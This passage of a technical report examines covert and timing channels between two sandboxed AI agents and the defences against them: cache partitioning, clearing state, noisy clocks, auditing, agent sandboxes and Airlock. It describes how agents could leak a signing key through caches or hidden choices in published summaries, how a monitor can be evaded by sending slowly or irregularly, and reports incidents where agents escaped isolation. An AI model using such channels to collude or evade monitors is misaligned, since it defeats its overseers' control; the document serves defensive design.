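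For a cache of size *S* with *w* blocks in each set, and pages of size *P*, the number of colours is

*S* / (*w* × *P*)

*Time Protection* tested the method on an Intel Haswell processor with a 256-kilobyte level-2 cache and 8 blocks per set. With 4-kilobyte pages, the cache has 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. The level-1 cache holds 32 kilobytes, also with 8 blocks per set, so it has only one colour and can't be divided this way.

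Colouring also divides memory. If there are eight colours and A has four, A can use only half of the physical memory, even if B needs very little. Eight colours allow at most eight partitions. Hypervisors often use large pages of 2 megabytes to make address translation faster, but each large page contains every colour, so a hypervisor that uses colouring would have to give up large pages. PR/SM has a similar problem because it gives each partition one contiguous block of memory. Two partitions can't share a physical page, which rules out page merging and shared copies of libraries.

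Some processors can divide the cache themselves. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology divides it by *ways*, the positions within each set. If the last-level cache has 16 ways, the hypervisor can let A fill eight and B the other eight. This works with large pages and doesn't restrict the partitions' memory. But the hardware limits only where a partition can place new data, and a partition can still read data cached in any of the 16 ways. So the cache channel through merged pages stays open unless the operator turns merging off.

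Neither method divides the path to memory. Intel processors can limit how much memory bandwidth each core uses, but *Time Protection* considers these limits too approximate to prevent covert channels. It concludes that closing the memory-bus channel while both partitions run at once is probably impossible on the hardware of its time. Its design avoids the problem by running only one partition at a time across all cores.

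### Clearing state between turns

When A and B take turns on a core, A leaves traces in the level-1 caches, the branch predictors and the translation lookaside buffer. Since colouring can't divide these structures, the operating system has to clear them before B runs. *Time Protection* combines this clearing with page colouring in an experimental version of the seL4 kernel. When A's turn ends, the kernel does the following:

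1. It blocks the interrupts that belong to A.
2. It switches to a separate copy of the kernel that serves only B.
3. It allows B's interrupts and clears the state inside the core.
4. It loads the few pieces of kernel data that all partitions share, so that they are in the cache whatever A did.
5. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer signalled the end of A's turn.
6. It lets B run.

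Each partition needs its own kernel because system calls also leave traces in the cache. If A and B shared a kernel, A could signal to B by choosing which system calls to make, even if their own memory had different colours.

The kernel can close another channel by blocking interrupts. A can set a timer to go off during B's turn, which makes the kernel interrupt B. In the experiment, B normally ran for 10 ms without interruption. When A used the timer, the standard deviation of B's uninterrupted running time rose from 0 to 5 ms, which made the signal easy to read. After the kernel partitioned interrupts, the deviation returned to 0.

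The wait in step 5 is needed because clearing a cache takes longer when it holds more modified data, which the processor must first write back to memory. Without the wait, A could signal to B by modifying a lot of data or a little, and B could measure how long it was off the core. On the Arm processor, this channel carried 1.4 bits per symbol. *Padding* the switch to a fixed duration hides the difference. According to *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), the padding must cover the slowest possible clearing and any delay in handling the timer, such as when the kernel is busy with a system call.

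#### What the experiments found

The table gives selected results from *Time Protection*, in bits per symbol. The last column is the upper limit from shuffled data.

| Channel | No defence | With time protection | Limit for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, level-1 data cache | 4.0 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Intel, level-2 cache | 2.7 | 0.0505 | 0.0037 |
| Intel, branch history | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Arm, level-1 data cache | 2.0 | 0.0302 | 0.0397 |
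| Arm, level-2 cache | 1.9 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| Arm, duration of the switch (length of B's turns) | 1.4 | 0.0163 | 0.0246 |

The clear failure is the Intel level-2 cache. *Time Protection* attributes the remaining leak to the prefetcher, which loads data it expects a program to need soon. The prefetcher keeps its own record of past accesses, which the processor has no instruction to clear. Turning the prefetcher off reduced the leak to 0.0064 bits per symbol, still above 0.0041, the most that chance would explain. If A could send 500 symbols per second, as in the shared-kernel experiment, the leak with the prefetcher on would carry about 25 bits per second, enough to send the signing key in about 10 seconds. With the prefetcher off, sending the key would take about 80 seconds.

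Emptying all the caches and turning off the prefetcher closed this channel, but a switch then took 271 microseconds instead of 30. On the Arm processor, a full clearing took 414 microseconds instead of about 27. These are averages for particular workloads. In the worst case, emptying every cache and reloading the data afterwards took 0.52 ms on Intel and 1.15 ms on Arm, which is 5 to 12 per cent of the processor's time with turns of 10 ms.

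Time protection itself added much less overhead. With half of the cache, most programs in a standard benchmark set ran less than 2 per cent slower on Intel and less than 1 per cent slower on Arm. One program that needed a large cache ran 6.5 per cent slower on Arm, but 2.5 per cent slower with three quarters of the cache. In *Time Protection*'s tests of selected programs running beside one that constantly attacked the caches, the complete defence, including padding, slowed them by between zero and 5.5 per cent, except for one that ran faster because the attacker could no longer evict its data.

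#### Processors built for clearing

On Intel, *Time Protection* had to clear the level-1 caches by filling them with other data, which is slow and depends on guesses about which data the cache will replace. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) found this kind of clearing highly ineffective on its processor, even though it made a switch 50 times slower. A new instruction, `fence.t`, which clears the state in hardware, closed the channels and made a switch less than 30 per cent slower.

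*Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* developed the instruction further. Clearing only the well-known structures was not enough, because the processor also kept state in small components such as the random-number generator that chooses which cache block to replace. The most effective version clears everything in the core except the state that programs are entitled to keep, so designers don't need to identify every component that might leak. At 1,000 switches per second on a 1 GHz processor, it used 0.3 per cent of the processor's time with one type of level-1 cache and 2.1 per cent with another. The additional circuits took up 0.13 per cent of the area.

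Fast processors are harder to clear because some of the state that affects timing is also needed to keep a program's values. For example, they keep a table that records where each of a program's registers is physically stored. The table affects timing, but erasing it would lose the values. With *fence.t.s*, the operating system therefore saves the registers to memory first and restores them afterwards. The method needed only one new instruction on the OpenC910, a commercial processor design, and programs ran 1.0 per cent slower on average. The padding took 15,000 cycles out of every 10 million, or 0.15 per cent, so most of the slowdown probably came from restarting with empty caches and predictors.

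These results come from open processor designs running on test boards. A company can't add such an instruction to an Intel, AMD or IBM server, so it has to test which state the existing instructions leave behind.

#### Progress towards a proof

In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) set out to extend seL4's information-flow proof to time protection. Nobody outside the manufacturer knows the exact order in which a processor accesses memory, so they replace that order with the set of all addresses that a partition might touch. If this set always stays within the partition's own share, any order of accesses is safe.

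The result holds only if the system model tracks those addresses and the hardware meets a written contract, which includes being able to clear its state. It also assumes one core without multithreading, and excludes shared connections and memory controllers. Sison confirms in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the effort still relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. The proof is still unfinished, but according to the programme of the seL4 Summit (2026), a conference on the kernel, a new approach has removed the main cause of the damage that earlier attempts did to seL4's existing proofs.

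To use time protection in the two-agent example, the company would have to let A and B take turns on the whole machine. If A's work could use only four cores of a 64-core server, the other 60 would be idle during A's turns.

### What cloud scheduling achieves

Cloud operators use cheaper measures that are available on ordinary servers:

- **Multithreading off.** This ends simultaneous contention inside a core, but the operator loses some throughput.
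- **Core scheduling.** This Linux feature gives each group of programs a tag and lets two programs run on one core at the same time only if their tags match. The operator keeps multithreading within each virtual machine, but part of a core stays idle when no matching program is ready.
- **Page merging off.** This closes the merged-page channels at the cost of extra memory.
- **Dedicated hosts.** One customer rents a whole physical server, which removes all sharing with other customers inside it.

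Firecracker's guide for production servers recommends turning off multithreading and page merging. *Time Protection* reported that hypervisor vendors were already advising customers not to let virtual machines share a core, and that no public cloud was known to merge pages between virtual machines.

These measures mainly protect customers from side channels. *Time Protection* explains that a cloud can't prevent covert channels between virtual machines that can reach the outside world, since those machines can communicate over the network. This reasoning doesn't apply to the two-agent example, because A has no network access. The company therefore can't assume that a cloud's standard protections are enough, even if they are reasonable for the cloud's usual customers.

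If the company rents a dedicated host and runs both agents on it, other customers can't spy on A, but A and B still share the host's caches and memory. Giving each agent its own dedicated host removes every channel inside the server, including the memory path, and doesn't depend on the processor's undocumented behaviour. The agents could still signal through a shared disk service, network switch or model server.

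Core scheduling stops A and B from running on one core at the same time, but they can still take turns on it. Unless the operator also clears the core's state between turns, A can leave a pattern in the caches for B to read. Giving each agent its own cores closes both this channel and the one that requires A and B to share a core at the same time.

### Narrowing channels with clocks and noise

If two partitions have to share a resource, the hypervisor can make the effects of sharing harder to measure, for example by giving B a less precise clock. Suppose A can delay each of B's memory reads by 336 nanoseconds, the effect that Song and colleagues measured between GPUs. A clock that advances once per millisecond can't show such a small delay. But if B makes 3,000 reads in a row, the delays add up to about a millisecond, which B can detect, so the coarse clock slows the channel but doesn't close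 it.

B can also make its own clock. Buckley and colleagues point out that a program can observe its own rate of progress, for instance by counting how many times it completes a piece of work between two ticks. With two processors, B can run a counter on one and read it from the other.

The designers of the VAX security kernel, a hypervisor that Digital Equipment Corporation built in the 1980s, accounted for such improvised clocks. Their method, *fuzzy time*, added noise to every clock available to a virtual machine. The hypervisor randomised the intervals between clock ticks. Because a disk can serve as a clock, it also randomised when it reported that I/O operations had finished. The method was mainly aimed at a fast covert channel that used contention for the memory bus.

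Fuzzy time is harder to apply to an agent with web access. B could send a request to an outside server before and after a measurement, and the server's clock would show how long the measurement took. The proxy would also have to add random delays to B's web traffic. *Time Protection* considers it infeasible to deny attackers access to real time except in extremely constrained situations.

#### Why averaging defeats noise

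Suppose a one from A makes B's measurement longer by *δ*, and the hypervisor adds random noise with a standard deviation of *σ*. If A repeats each bit *n* times and the noise is independent each time, B can average its *n* measurements. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of only *σ*/√*n*. To get 99 per cent of the bits right with normally distributed noise, B needs about

*n* = 22 (*σ*/*δ*)²

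measurements per bit. If the noise is ten times as large as the signal, *n* is 2,200. At 1,000 measurements per second, each bit takes 2.2 seconds, and the signing key takes a little over nine minutes. An ideal code could be about four times faster than simple repetition.

Because of the square in the formula, doubling the noise makes the channel four times slower, but no finite amount of noise reduces the rate to zero. If B could still take 1,000 measurements per second by keeping many requests in progress, *σ* would have to be more than 2,000 times *δ* to prevent even an ideal code from leaking the signing key within 90 days. For example, if A could shift B's delays by 1 ms, the random delays would need a standard deviation of over two seconds.

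Noise that follows a pattern is even weaker, because B can learn the pattern and subtract it. The hypervisor must also keep its random numbers secret from both agents.

#### Releasing results at fixed times

A trusted component can release results only at fixed times instead of adding random delays. For example, the host could report finished disk operations to B every 10 ms, whether they took 1 ms or 9 ms. If every operation finishes in time, B learns nothing from the delay. However, fast operations then take as long as slow ones.

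If an operation misses its slot, it has to wait for the next one, and B can detect that. The company can't base the interval on the delays it sees in normal use, because A can deliberately create the worst case. If the presence of a message could reveal A's activity, the component must also release something in every slot. On a network, this means sending dummy messages that look like real ones.

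*Time Protection* describes a related design called StopWatch, which runs three copies of a system and releases each visible event at the median of their three times. If A shares a server with only one copy, delaying that copy has a limited effect, because the median never falls outside the range of the other two copies' times. StopWatch was effective, but it had a heavy performance penalty and required three times the computing work.

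#### Sending data one way

The company may want B to send documentation to A, which the policy allows. But reliable transfer normally requires A to acknowledge each message. A could then signal to B by varying how quickly it acknowledges them, so a connection meant to be one-way would carry information both ways.

The *Pump*, a device that Kang and Moskowitz designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), narrows this channel. It stores each message from B, acknowledges it to B, and passes it to A separately. The Pump delays its acknowledgements by random amounts whose average follows A's recent speed. B therefore slows down when A does, which keeps the Pump's memory from filling up, but B can't see when A accepted any particular message.

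A can still signal by changing the average. For instance, if the Pump averages over the last 30 messages and A takes an extra 300 ms over one of them, B's expected delay rises by only 10 ms. A would have to keep up the change over many messages for B to detect it through the random delays. Acknowledging at a fixed rate would remove this channel, but if A stayed slow for long enough, the Pump would have to discard messages without being able to notify B.

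Designers of current systems have the same problem. Sison (2026) presented ways to add shared memory and notifications between seL4 partitions in a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*. The aim is for one-way communication to have no timing channel in the backward direction. Proving that these mechanisms enforce time protection is future work.

### Watching for use

Auditing leaves a channel open and is meant to detect its use. For many storage channels, the trusted software carries out every step and can log it. A program that repeatedly fills a quota, or requests the same unavailable lock thousands of times, leaves a clear record. PR/SM's security log instead records security-relevant actions by administrators, so it can show that someone enabled a shared path but not that A used the path to signal.

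IBM's log holds 30 megabytes. Each entry takes 40 to 400 bytes, so the log has room for roughly 75,000 to 750,000 entries. When it fills up, the system deletes the oldest entries until the log is 67 per cent full. The company should therefore copy the log regularly to storage that neither agent can change.

Detecting timing channels requires evidence other than logs, because ordinary memory accesses aren't logged. A monitor can look for patterns in the processor's counts of events such as cache misses. CC-Hunter, a detector that Chen and Venkataramani proposed in 2014, adds hardware to track conflicts over shared resources. A sender using a memory bus tends to alternate between quiet periods and dense bursts of conflicts, so CC-Hunter looks for recurring bursts. For a cache, it records which program evicts whose data and looks for a repeating sequence of evictions.

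Ordinary programs can also behave regularly, which can cause false alarms. A video encoder does a burst of work for every frame, and a database may write its changes to disk at fixed intervals. If a monitor tests a pair of partitions every ten seconds, even a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces about nine false alarms a day, or more than 860 across 100 pairs. The company then has to investigate them all or raise the threshold, which makes real signals easier to miss.

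An attacker who knows about the monitor can avoid regular patterns. A and B can agree on a random-looking schedule in advance, or send so slowly that the signal disappears among other activity. At one bit per minute, sending the signing key would take a little over four hours. A sender can also choose a channel that relies mostly on events the monitor doesn't count, such as the compressed-cache channel, which needed fewer than one cache miss for every two bits.

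The delay before an alarm also matters. At the rate Maurice and colleagues reached through a cache, the agents would send the signing key across the partition long before a ten-second test ended. The company could then replace the key, but this helps only if it does so before an attacker signs a malicious release. If the agents were leaking the 100-megabyte repository, an alarm within a minute would let the company stop them before they had leaked 3 per cent of it.

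### The measures compared

| Measure | Channels closed or narrowed | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR/SM's trusted configuration | Closes channels through shared devices, paths, stored configurations and internal networks | More devices and adapters, and no automatic sharing of spare resources | Shared processors, caches and the path to memory |
| Dedicated processors | Close turn-taking on a core | Unused processor time | Outer caches and the path to memory |
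| Page colouring | Closes evictions in the coloured caches | Less cache and memory for each partition; usually under 2% slower in tests | State inside the core, and memory bandwidth |
| Cache-way allocation | Closes evictions in the last-level cache | Less cache for each partition | Data that both partitions can access, and memory bandwidth |
| Clearing and padding | Closes channels through state left in a core | About 0.3–2% with special instructions | State that the processor can't clear, and anything the partitions use simultaneously |
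| Taking turns on the whole machine | Closes simultaneous contention, including for memory | Idle cores during each turn | State left from the previous turn, unless cleared |
| Core scheduling, or multithreading off | Closes simultaneous contention inside a core | Some lost throughput | State left in the core, outer caches and the path to memory |
| Page merging off | Closes channels through merged pages | More memory | All contention channels |
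| Separate hosts for A and B | Close all channels inside the server | A second server | Shared networks, storage and model servers |
| Coarse or random clocks | Narrow timing channels | Programs lose precise time | Averaging, home-made and outside clocks, and storage channels |
| Random delays | Narrow timing channels | Slower operations | A rate that falls with the square of the noise |
| Release at fixed times | Closes timing of the released results if none misses its slot | Every result takes as long as the slowest | Missed slots |
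| The Pump | Narrows the return channel through acknowledgements | Another trusted component, and slower acknowledgements | Slow changes in the average delay |
| Auditing and detection | Close nothing, but can limit how long a leak lasts | False alarms and time to investigate them | Short messages, slow messages and unmonitored channels |

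## Building and judging a sandbox for AI agents

A company could apply all of these measures and still lose the signing key through a folder that both agents can use. So it should start with what each agent needs. It can then put the checks where the agents can't alter them, send everything through one exit, and work out what could still leak.

### What each agent needs

Suppose agent A reviews code and its only output is a short summary of each change, which the company publishes in a change log. A needs the repository, the tools that build and test it, and a model server. Agent B needs the proxy, a model server and some disk space for its notes. Neither agent needs any other connection for its work, and any extra connection could be a path between them.

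A does not need the signing key, because only the release process uses it. The company can move the key to a signing service that gives out signatures but never the key. A person should approve each signature, because an attacker who could make A request one would not need the key.

In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose building an operating system around such a list. Before an agent starts, it submits a *manifest* of the documents it will read, the internet domains it will contact, the tools it will use, the places it will write to and the steps that need a person's approval. The system then generates an interface with only the functions the manifest requires, so an agent that declared no network access has no function for opening a connection. The interface also replaces general operations, such as opening any file or starting any program, with narrow ones, such as fetching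 a document from an approved address or running unit tests.

AgenticOS is a conceptual design, and Zhao and colleagues give no measurements. Coding agents are a hard case for it because unit tests run code. An agent that wrote the code could use "run unit tests" to run almost any program, so the tests would need their own sandbox.

A list of permitted functions also doesn't show what an agent can do by combining them. An agent permitted to read a document, summarise it and send a message could use all three to leak the document. Zhao and colleagues propose attaching a label to data when it enters and checking the label at every output. In the two-agent example, everything derived from the repository would carry a label that allows it to go only to the change log.

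### Where to put the checks

An agent that breaks through the barrier between itself and a check can disable the check. OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents, sends every outgoing connection through a proxy that blocks traffic to any destination the user hasn't approved. In the version that Red Hat tested in July 2026, the proxy ran on the same kernel as the agent, so an agent that took control of the kernel could have disabled the proxy.

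Red Hat set up the same coding agent with OpenShell alone, with a Kata microVM alone, and with OpenShell inside the microVM. It then tried a command that sent secrets to an outside server and an exploit that used a Linux kernel flaw to alter files other containers were using. OpenShell alone stopped only the command, the microVM alone stopped only the kernel exploit, and the combination stopped both.

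Red Hat sells the microVM product and chose one attack for each layer. The test is therefore evidence that neither layer replaces the other, but it doesn't show that the two together are enough. When the layers are combined, the proxy and the agent still share a kernel, now inside the microVM. An agent that took over this kernel could disable the proxy, and the microVM would not filter the agent's network traffic in its place. Red Hat ran its two attacks separately, so its results don't cover this case.

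Kata blocked the kernel exploit, which worked by corrupting the host's page cache. But Abudraham and colleagues found that a timing signal could still pass between Kata sandboxes through data in the host's cache. So a sandbox can stop an agent from changing its neighbour's cached files without stopping it from signalling through them.

#### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes run each agent in a microVM. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, a proxy on the host carries all outgoing TCP traffic. The proxy checks each destination and adds the credentials for AI services, so the credentials never enter the microVM. An agent that takes over its own kernel still can't alter the proxy, because it runs outside the microVM. Sandboxes have no direct network connection to one another.

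Users can open other paths, however. Sandboxes for supported agents can share a folder of *skills*, which are instructions and scripts that agents reuse. Docker warns that an agent with write access can change what another agent later reads, so with that access A could save the key there for B. Docker describes the folder as read-only by default in one place and as read-write in another, so the company should turn sharing off explicitly. Some tool servers also run on the host, outside every sandbox, and two agents that use the same server may be able to communicate through its stored data.

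Two of Docker's convenience features affect the signing key. Clone mode gives the agent a private copy of the user's repository to edit and a read-only view of the original. The agent can read every file in the original, including password files that the user never added to version control. Docker also forwards the host's SSH agent, a program that holds login keys, unless the user disables this. The keys stay on the host, but any program in the sandbox can use them to create signatures.

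#### SideKernel

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs. The sandbox shares the user's current folder with the agent and keeps the agent's login details in a proxy on the host. The user can block all outgoing traffic except requests to the model provider, but can't approve other destinations individually. That would suit A better than B, which needs the web.

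SideKernel starts a new microVM for each session, but a `save` command keeps installed packages and settings for later sessions and other sandboxes. If agents A and B used the same saved image, A could leave data in it for B to find. An operator should give each agent its own image.

| Design | Kernel under the agent | What two agents may share | What carries files and network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
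| OpenShell, as Red Hat tested it | The host's | The host's kernel and file cache | The host's kernel, with a proxy running on it |
| OpenShell inside a Kata microVM | Its own | The host and hypervisor | A proxy inside the microVM, then the host |
| Docker Sandboxes | Its own | The host, its proxy, the skills folder and tool servers | The host |
| SideKernel | Its own | The host and saved images | The host |

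A buyer can't tell from the evaluations of these products how well they block covert channels. Prasakis ran 23 tests on five sandboxes, and Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19, but the tests covered convenience features such as sharing files and keeping settings. Red Hat tested for escape from the sandbox and theft of data over the network. Docker lists five isolation layers, none of which concerns processor caches or the path to memory. To find out, the buyer would have to run a sender in one sandbox and a receiver in another, then measure how much data gets through.

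### Airlock

In Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, an agent that broke into the host would control the proxy and the files. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock (November 2026) to keep the checks working even if the agent breaks into the host. The agent runs in one confidential VM, and a second, the Airlock VM, performs the agent's input and output.

Airlock relies on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), in which a small piece of trusted firmware controls the memory of each confidential VM. The host still supplies memory and schedules the processors. Abdollahi and colleagues changed the firmware and the kernels of both VMs so that a request travels as follows:

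1. At startup, each VM gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other by a hash of its initial contents.
2. If the policies agree, the firmware gives the two VMs a block of memory that nobody else can reach. It also ends all memory sharing between the agent's VM and the host. Neither VM can change its policy afterwards.
3. To open a file or a connection, the agent's VM places a request in the shared block. The request uses the standard virtio format, so agents run without modification.
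4. The agent's VM calls the firmware, which interrupts the Airlock VM without informing the host.
5. The Airlock VM checks the request against the user's policy. If the policy allows it, the Airlock VM carries it out with a network card and disk space that the host has assigned to it, and puts the reply in the shared block.

The agent has only fake credentials. The Airlock VM replaces them with real ones when it sends a request to an approved service.

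Karger and Safford's objection to service partitions also applies to the Airlock VM, which contains a whole Linux kernel. That kernel is part of the trusted computing base and has to handle hostile requests correctly. But each Airlock VM serves only one agent's VM, so two agents don't share a queue inside it the way they would in Xen's Dom0.

#### The audit log

The Airlock VM logs the policies in force, the decision on each file request, the connections the agent opens and the traffic that leaves the device. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so nobody can alter or remove a record without breaking the chain of hashes. The Airlock VM also copies the log to Azure Confidential Ledger, an outside service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones.

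A new HTTPS connection waits until the outside service confirms its record. File requests don't wait, and the Airlock VM sends their records in batches, every two seconds by default. An attacker who took over the VM could therefore erase only the last few seconds of the log. The VM also sends a record every ten seconds when nothing is happening, so a reviewer can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

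The log would be useful for investigating a theft over the network but much less useful for finding a covert channel. To save space, it combines all the reads and writes of an open file into one record, so it loses the timing of individual reads. It also doesn't cover the agent's use of memory or caches.

#### Measurements

No commercial processor supported CCA when Abdollahi and colleagues did this work. They used an emulator to check that Airlock worked, then measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost single-board computer. The board's chip lacks CCA hardware, so modified firmware imitated it. The timings are approximate and do not measure how well real CCA hardware would isolate the VMs.

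| Test | Comparison | With Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal between two VMs and back, median | 38.5 microseconds through the host | 9.9 microseconds |
| 64-byte message and reply | 35.3 microseconds within one VM | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256-kilobyte message and reply | 171.8 microseconds within one VM | 374.5 microseconds |
| Socket throughput | Both programs in one VM | 51–70% lower |
| Small writes, each forced to disk | Direct disk access | 35% lower throughput |
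| Average agent task | 85.7 seconds in one VM | 91.4 seconds, or 95.0 with the audit log |

The loss of throughput had little effect on the agent's tasks because the agent spent over 70 per cent of its time waiting for the language model. Time spent on local work rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. Most of the log's overhead came from delaying new connections, by an average of 259 milliseconds each. The test covered 12 tasks with six runs each, and Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

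#### Channels that remain

Airlock is meant to reduce covert channels between an agent and a malicious host. The channels through emulated device registers remain, because the agent's VM still hands control to the host whenever it uses such a register. Abdollahi and colleagues also list performance counters and effects inside the processor as remaining channels. The interrupt controller on their board also lets the host detect when one VM is signalling the other, which they expect a newer controller to fix. They give no rates for any of these channels.

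If the company used Airlock for both agents, each agent would have its own pair of VMs, and the host's file cache and proxy would no longer connect A to B. But all four VMs would still share the processor's outer caches and the path to memory. On a machine like the test board, they would also share a storage chip, because the prototype gives the Airlock VM only part of it.

### Channels inside permitted requests

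Every design so far lets approved requests through, and an agent can hide a message by choosing which approved request to send. Zhao and colleagues describe four ways to do this. The examples and numbers in the table are illustrations, not measurements from their paper.

| What the agent chooses | Example | Countermeasure | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Sending a request early or late | Release requests in fixed time windows | The choice of window |
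| Size | Any length from 1 to 4,096 bytes, which carries 12 bits | Pad to multiples of 1,024 bytes | Four possible sizes, or 2 bits |
| Presence | Using a function or not, which carries 1 bit | Limit the number of requests | 1 bit for each opportunity |
| Content | One of 16 acceptable summaries, which carries 4 bits | Use a fixed template or a list of allowed values | Any choice the template leaves |

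A trusted component can handle the first three mechanically, although each countermeasure adds delay or traffic. Content is harder to handle because the company wants the agent to choose it.

Suppose that for each code change, A could write any of 16 summaries that a reviewer would accept. If A and an outside reader have agreed on a number from 0 to 15 for each one, A's choice tells the reader log₂ 16 = 4 bits. In general, *n* outputs with *M* acceptable versions each can carry

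*n* log₂ *M*

bits. The 256-bit key therefore needs 256 / 4 = 64 summaries. Anyone can read the change log, so the attacker wouldn't even need B.

Partitioning can't stop this, even if A runs on its own server under a perfect hypervisor, because the summaries leave through a channel the company built for them. Inspection doesn't help either, because a reviewer would accept any of the 16 versions.

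Sixteen is also a low estimate for free text. A paragraph with 16 places where either of two phrases would do has 65,536 versions and can carry 16 bits, so the key would need only 16 paragraphs. A second model could rewrite each summary, which would change the wording but not necessarily which facts are mentioned. A template is more reliable. If A can fill in only the type of change and the part of the program it affects, with four options for each, there are at most 16 versions. If a separate program can work out the correct entries from the code, A has no choice left, but then the company doesn't need A to write the summary.

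Zhao and colleagues accept that nobody can eliminate these channels. They aim to reduce them to a rate that is "difficult to exploit in practice", but do not give a figure. For a short secret, the total number of bits matters more than the rate, and an agent that writes 20 summaries a day could send the key in a little over three days.

### Permissions or hardware first

Agents got around their isolation through software flaws, a configuration error and a service shared by supposedly separate agents, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Abdollahi and colleagues go further, writing that incident reviews show agents can bypass isolation through "advanced side and covert channels".

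The incidents support this claim only in a broad sense. The agents' use of the shared package service fits the definition of a storage channel. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found covert channels, but they did so when OpenAI had them attack isolated copies of its own infrastructure. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also lists communication across isolated tasks among the findings of these tests. The tests show what agents can do when asked to look for a way around isolation, but they don't show that an agent used a hardware timing channel in a real incident.

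This record suggests that ordinary permissions and network settings matter more than hardware channels. An agent with a shared folder or an unguarded connection does not need to leak data through cache timing. Exploiting a network gap also takes only one agent, while a covert channel needs a sender and a receiver that agree on a code. Many users do not sandbox their agents. In Prasakis's informal survey, only 26 of the 68 people who used coding agents currently ran them in a sandbox. Work on cache channels would be wasted for someone who runs a single agent with open web access, because the agent could upload the data.

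Dealing with both is most justified when the ordinary ways to send data out are already blocked. A has no network access, so a covert channel to B may be its only way to get data out before it publishes anything. The hardware channels are also fast enough to leak a short secret before anyone could react. And OpenAI's tests suggest that capable agents can find paths that a sandbox's designers missed.

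Better monitoring would not settle the dispute. When an OpenAI agent reached the internet in September 2026, a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and nobody stopped it for more than two hours. In two hours, a channel of 0.1 bits per second could carry the key almost three times.

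The company should fix permissions and network settings first, because they are easier to fix and a mistake in any one of them can make the rest of the work pointless. Whether it should go on to the hardware depends on what A holds and who else uses the machine. If A's partition contains a short secret and B can reach the web, the hardware channels matter as much as a shared folder would. The company can close those channels without analysing every cache by buying a second server, so that A and B no longer share hardware.

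### The verdict on the two-agent example

Suppose the company has moved the key to the signing service. The repository is still private, and the most damaging short message A could send might be an 8,000-bit description of a security flaw. If the company normally fixes such flaws within 30 days, all the channels out of A's partition together must carry fewer than 8,000 bits in that time, which is an average of about 0.003 bits per second.

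The table applies while A and B still share one server and one model server. "None" means the measure removes the channel if the trusted software works correctly. The company would still test each measure on its own machine.

| Channel from A | Measure | Remaining capacity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace records, load figures and performance data | Fixed trace buffer for each partition, and no access to figures that include the other agent | None | Accept |
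| Shared folders and saved images | Separate copies for each agent | None | Accept |
| Locks on package files | A separate package directory for each agent | None | Accept |
| Free space on the host's disk | Fixed allocations | None | Accept |
| Host's file cache and disk queue | A separate drive for each agent, assigned directly | None | Accept |
| Turns on a processor core | Dedicated cores, with multithreading off | None | Accept |
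| Last-level cache | Cache-way allocation, with page merging off | Unknown; 362 kbit/s in an undivided cache on EC2 | Reject unless a test shows otherwise |
| Path to memory | None that works while both agents run | 108–747 bit/s in tests from 2012 | Reject |
| Stored prompts on the model server | A salt that the proxy adds, and a fixed share of memory for each agent | None | Accept |
| Model server's queue | None on a shared server | Unmeasured; about 1 bit/s if A can send one bit with each prompt, once a second | Reject |
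| Published summaries | A template with 16 versions, and at most 20 summaries a day | 80 bits a day, or 0.0009 bit/s | Accept without the key in A's partition |

The path to memory and the model server's queue are each enough to rule out the shared arrangement, even if the last-level cache were divided. The company should give A its own server and its own model server, which also removes the cache channel. This requires a second machine and another copy of the model in GPU memory. A's server needs only two connections, one to the model server and one to the program that publishes the summaries.

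The summaries are then the main channel left. They can carry 2,400 bits in 30 days, which is within the limit. If the key had stayed in A's partition, A could have leaked it through the summaries in a little over three days, even from a separate server. Publishing any summary also breaks the rule that nothing may flow from A to B, because B can read the change log on the web. The company has to write this exception into its policy or keep the summaries private.

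The verdict holds only for this configuration. The company should repeat the assessment when any of the following happens:

- Someone puts another secret in A's partition, or an existing secret has to stay safe for longer. If flaws went unfixed for 100 days, the summaries could carry the whole description.
- The company runs more copies of A. Four copies could send 9,600 bits in 30 days, which is over the limit.
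- The template becomes looser, or A starts writing code that the company ships. A piece of code usually has far more acceptable versions than a short summary.
- The agents gain a service in common, such as a skills folder, a tool server, a package cache or a usage dashboard.
- The processor model, firmware, hypervisor or placement of the partitions changes.
- The model server's operator changes how it stores prompts, forms batches or routes requests.
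- Researchers publish a new channel in hardware or software that the company uses.
- The company switches to a more capable model, which may find flaws or channels that the previous one could not. OpenAI likewise says that it adapts its safeguards to each model's capabilities, environment and level of risk.
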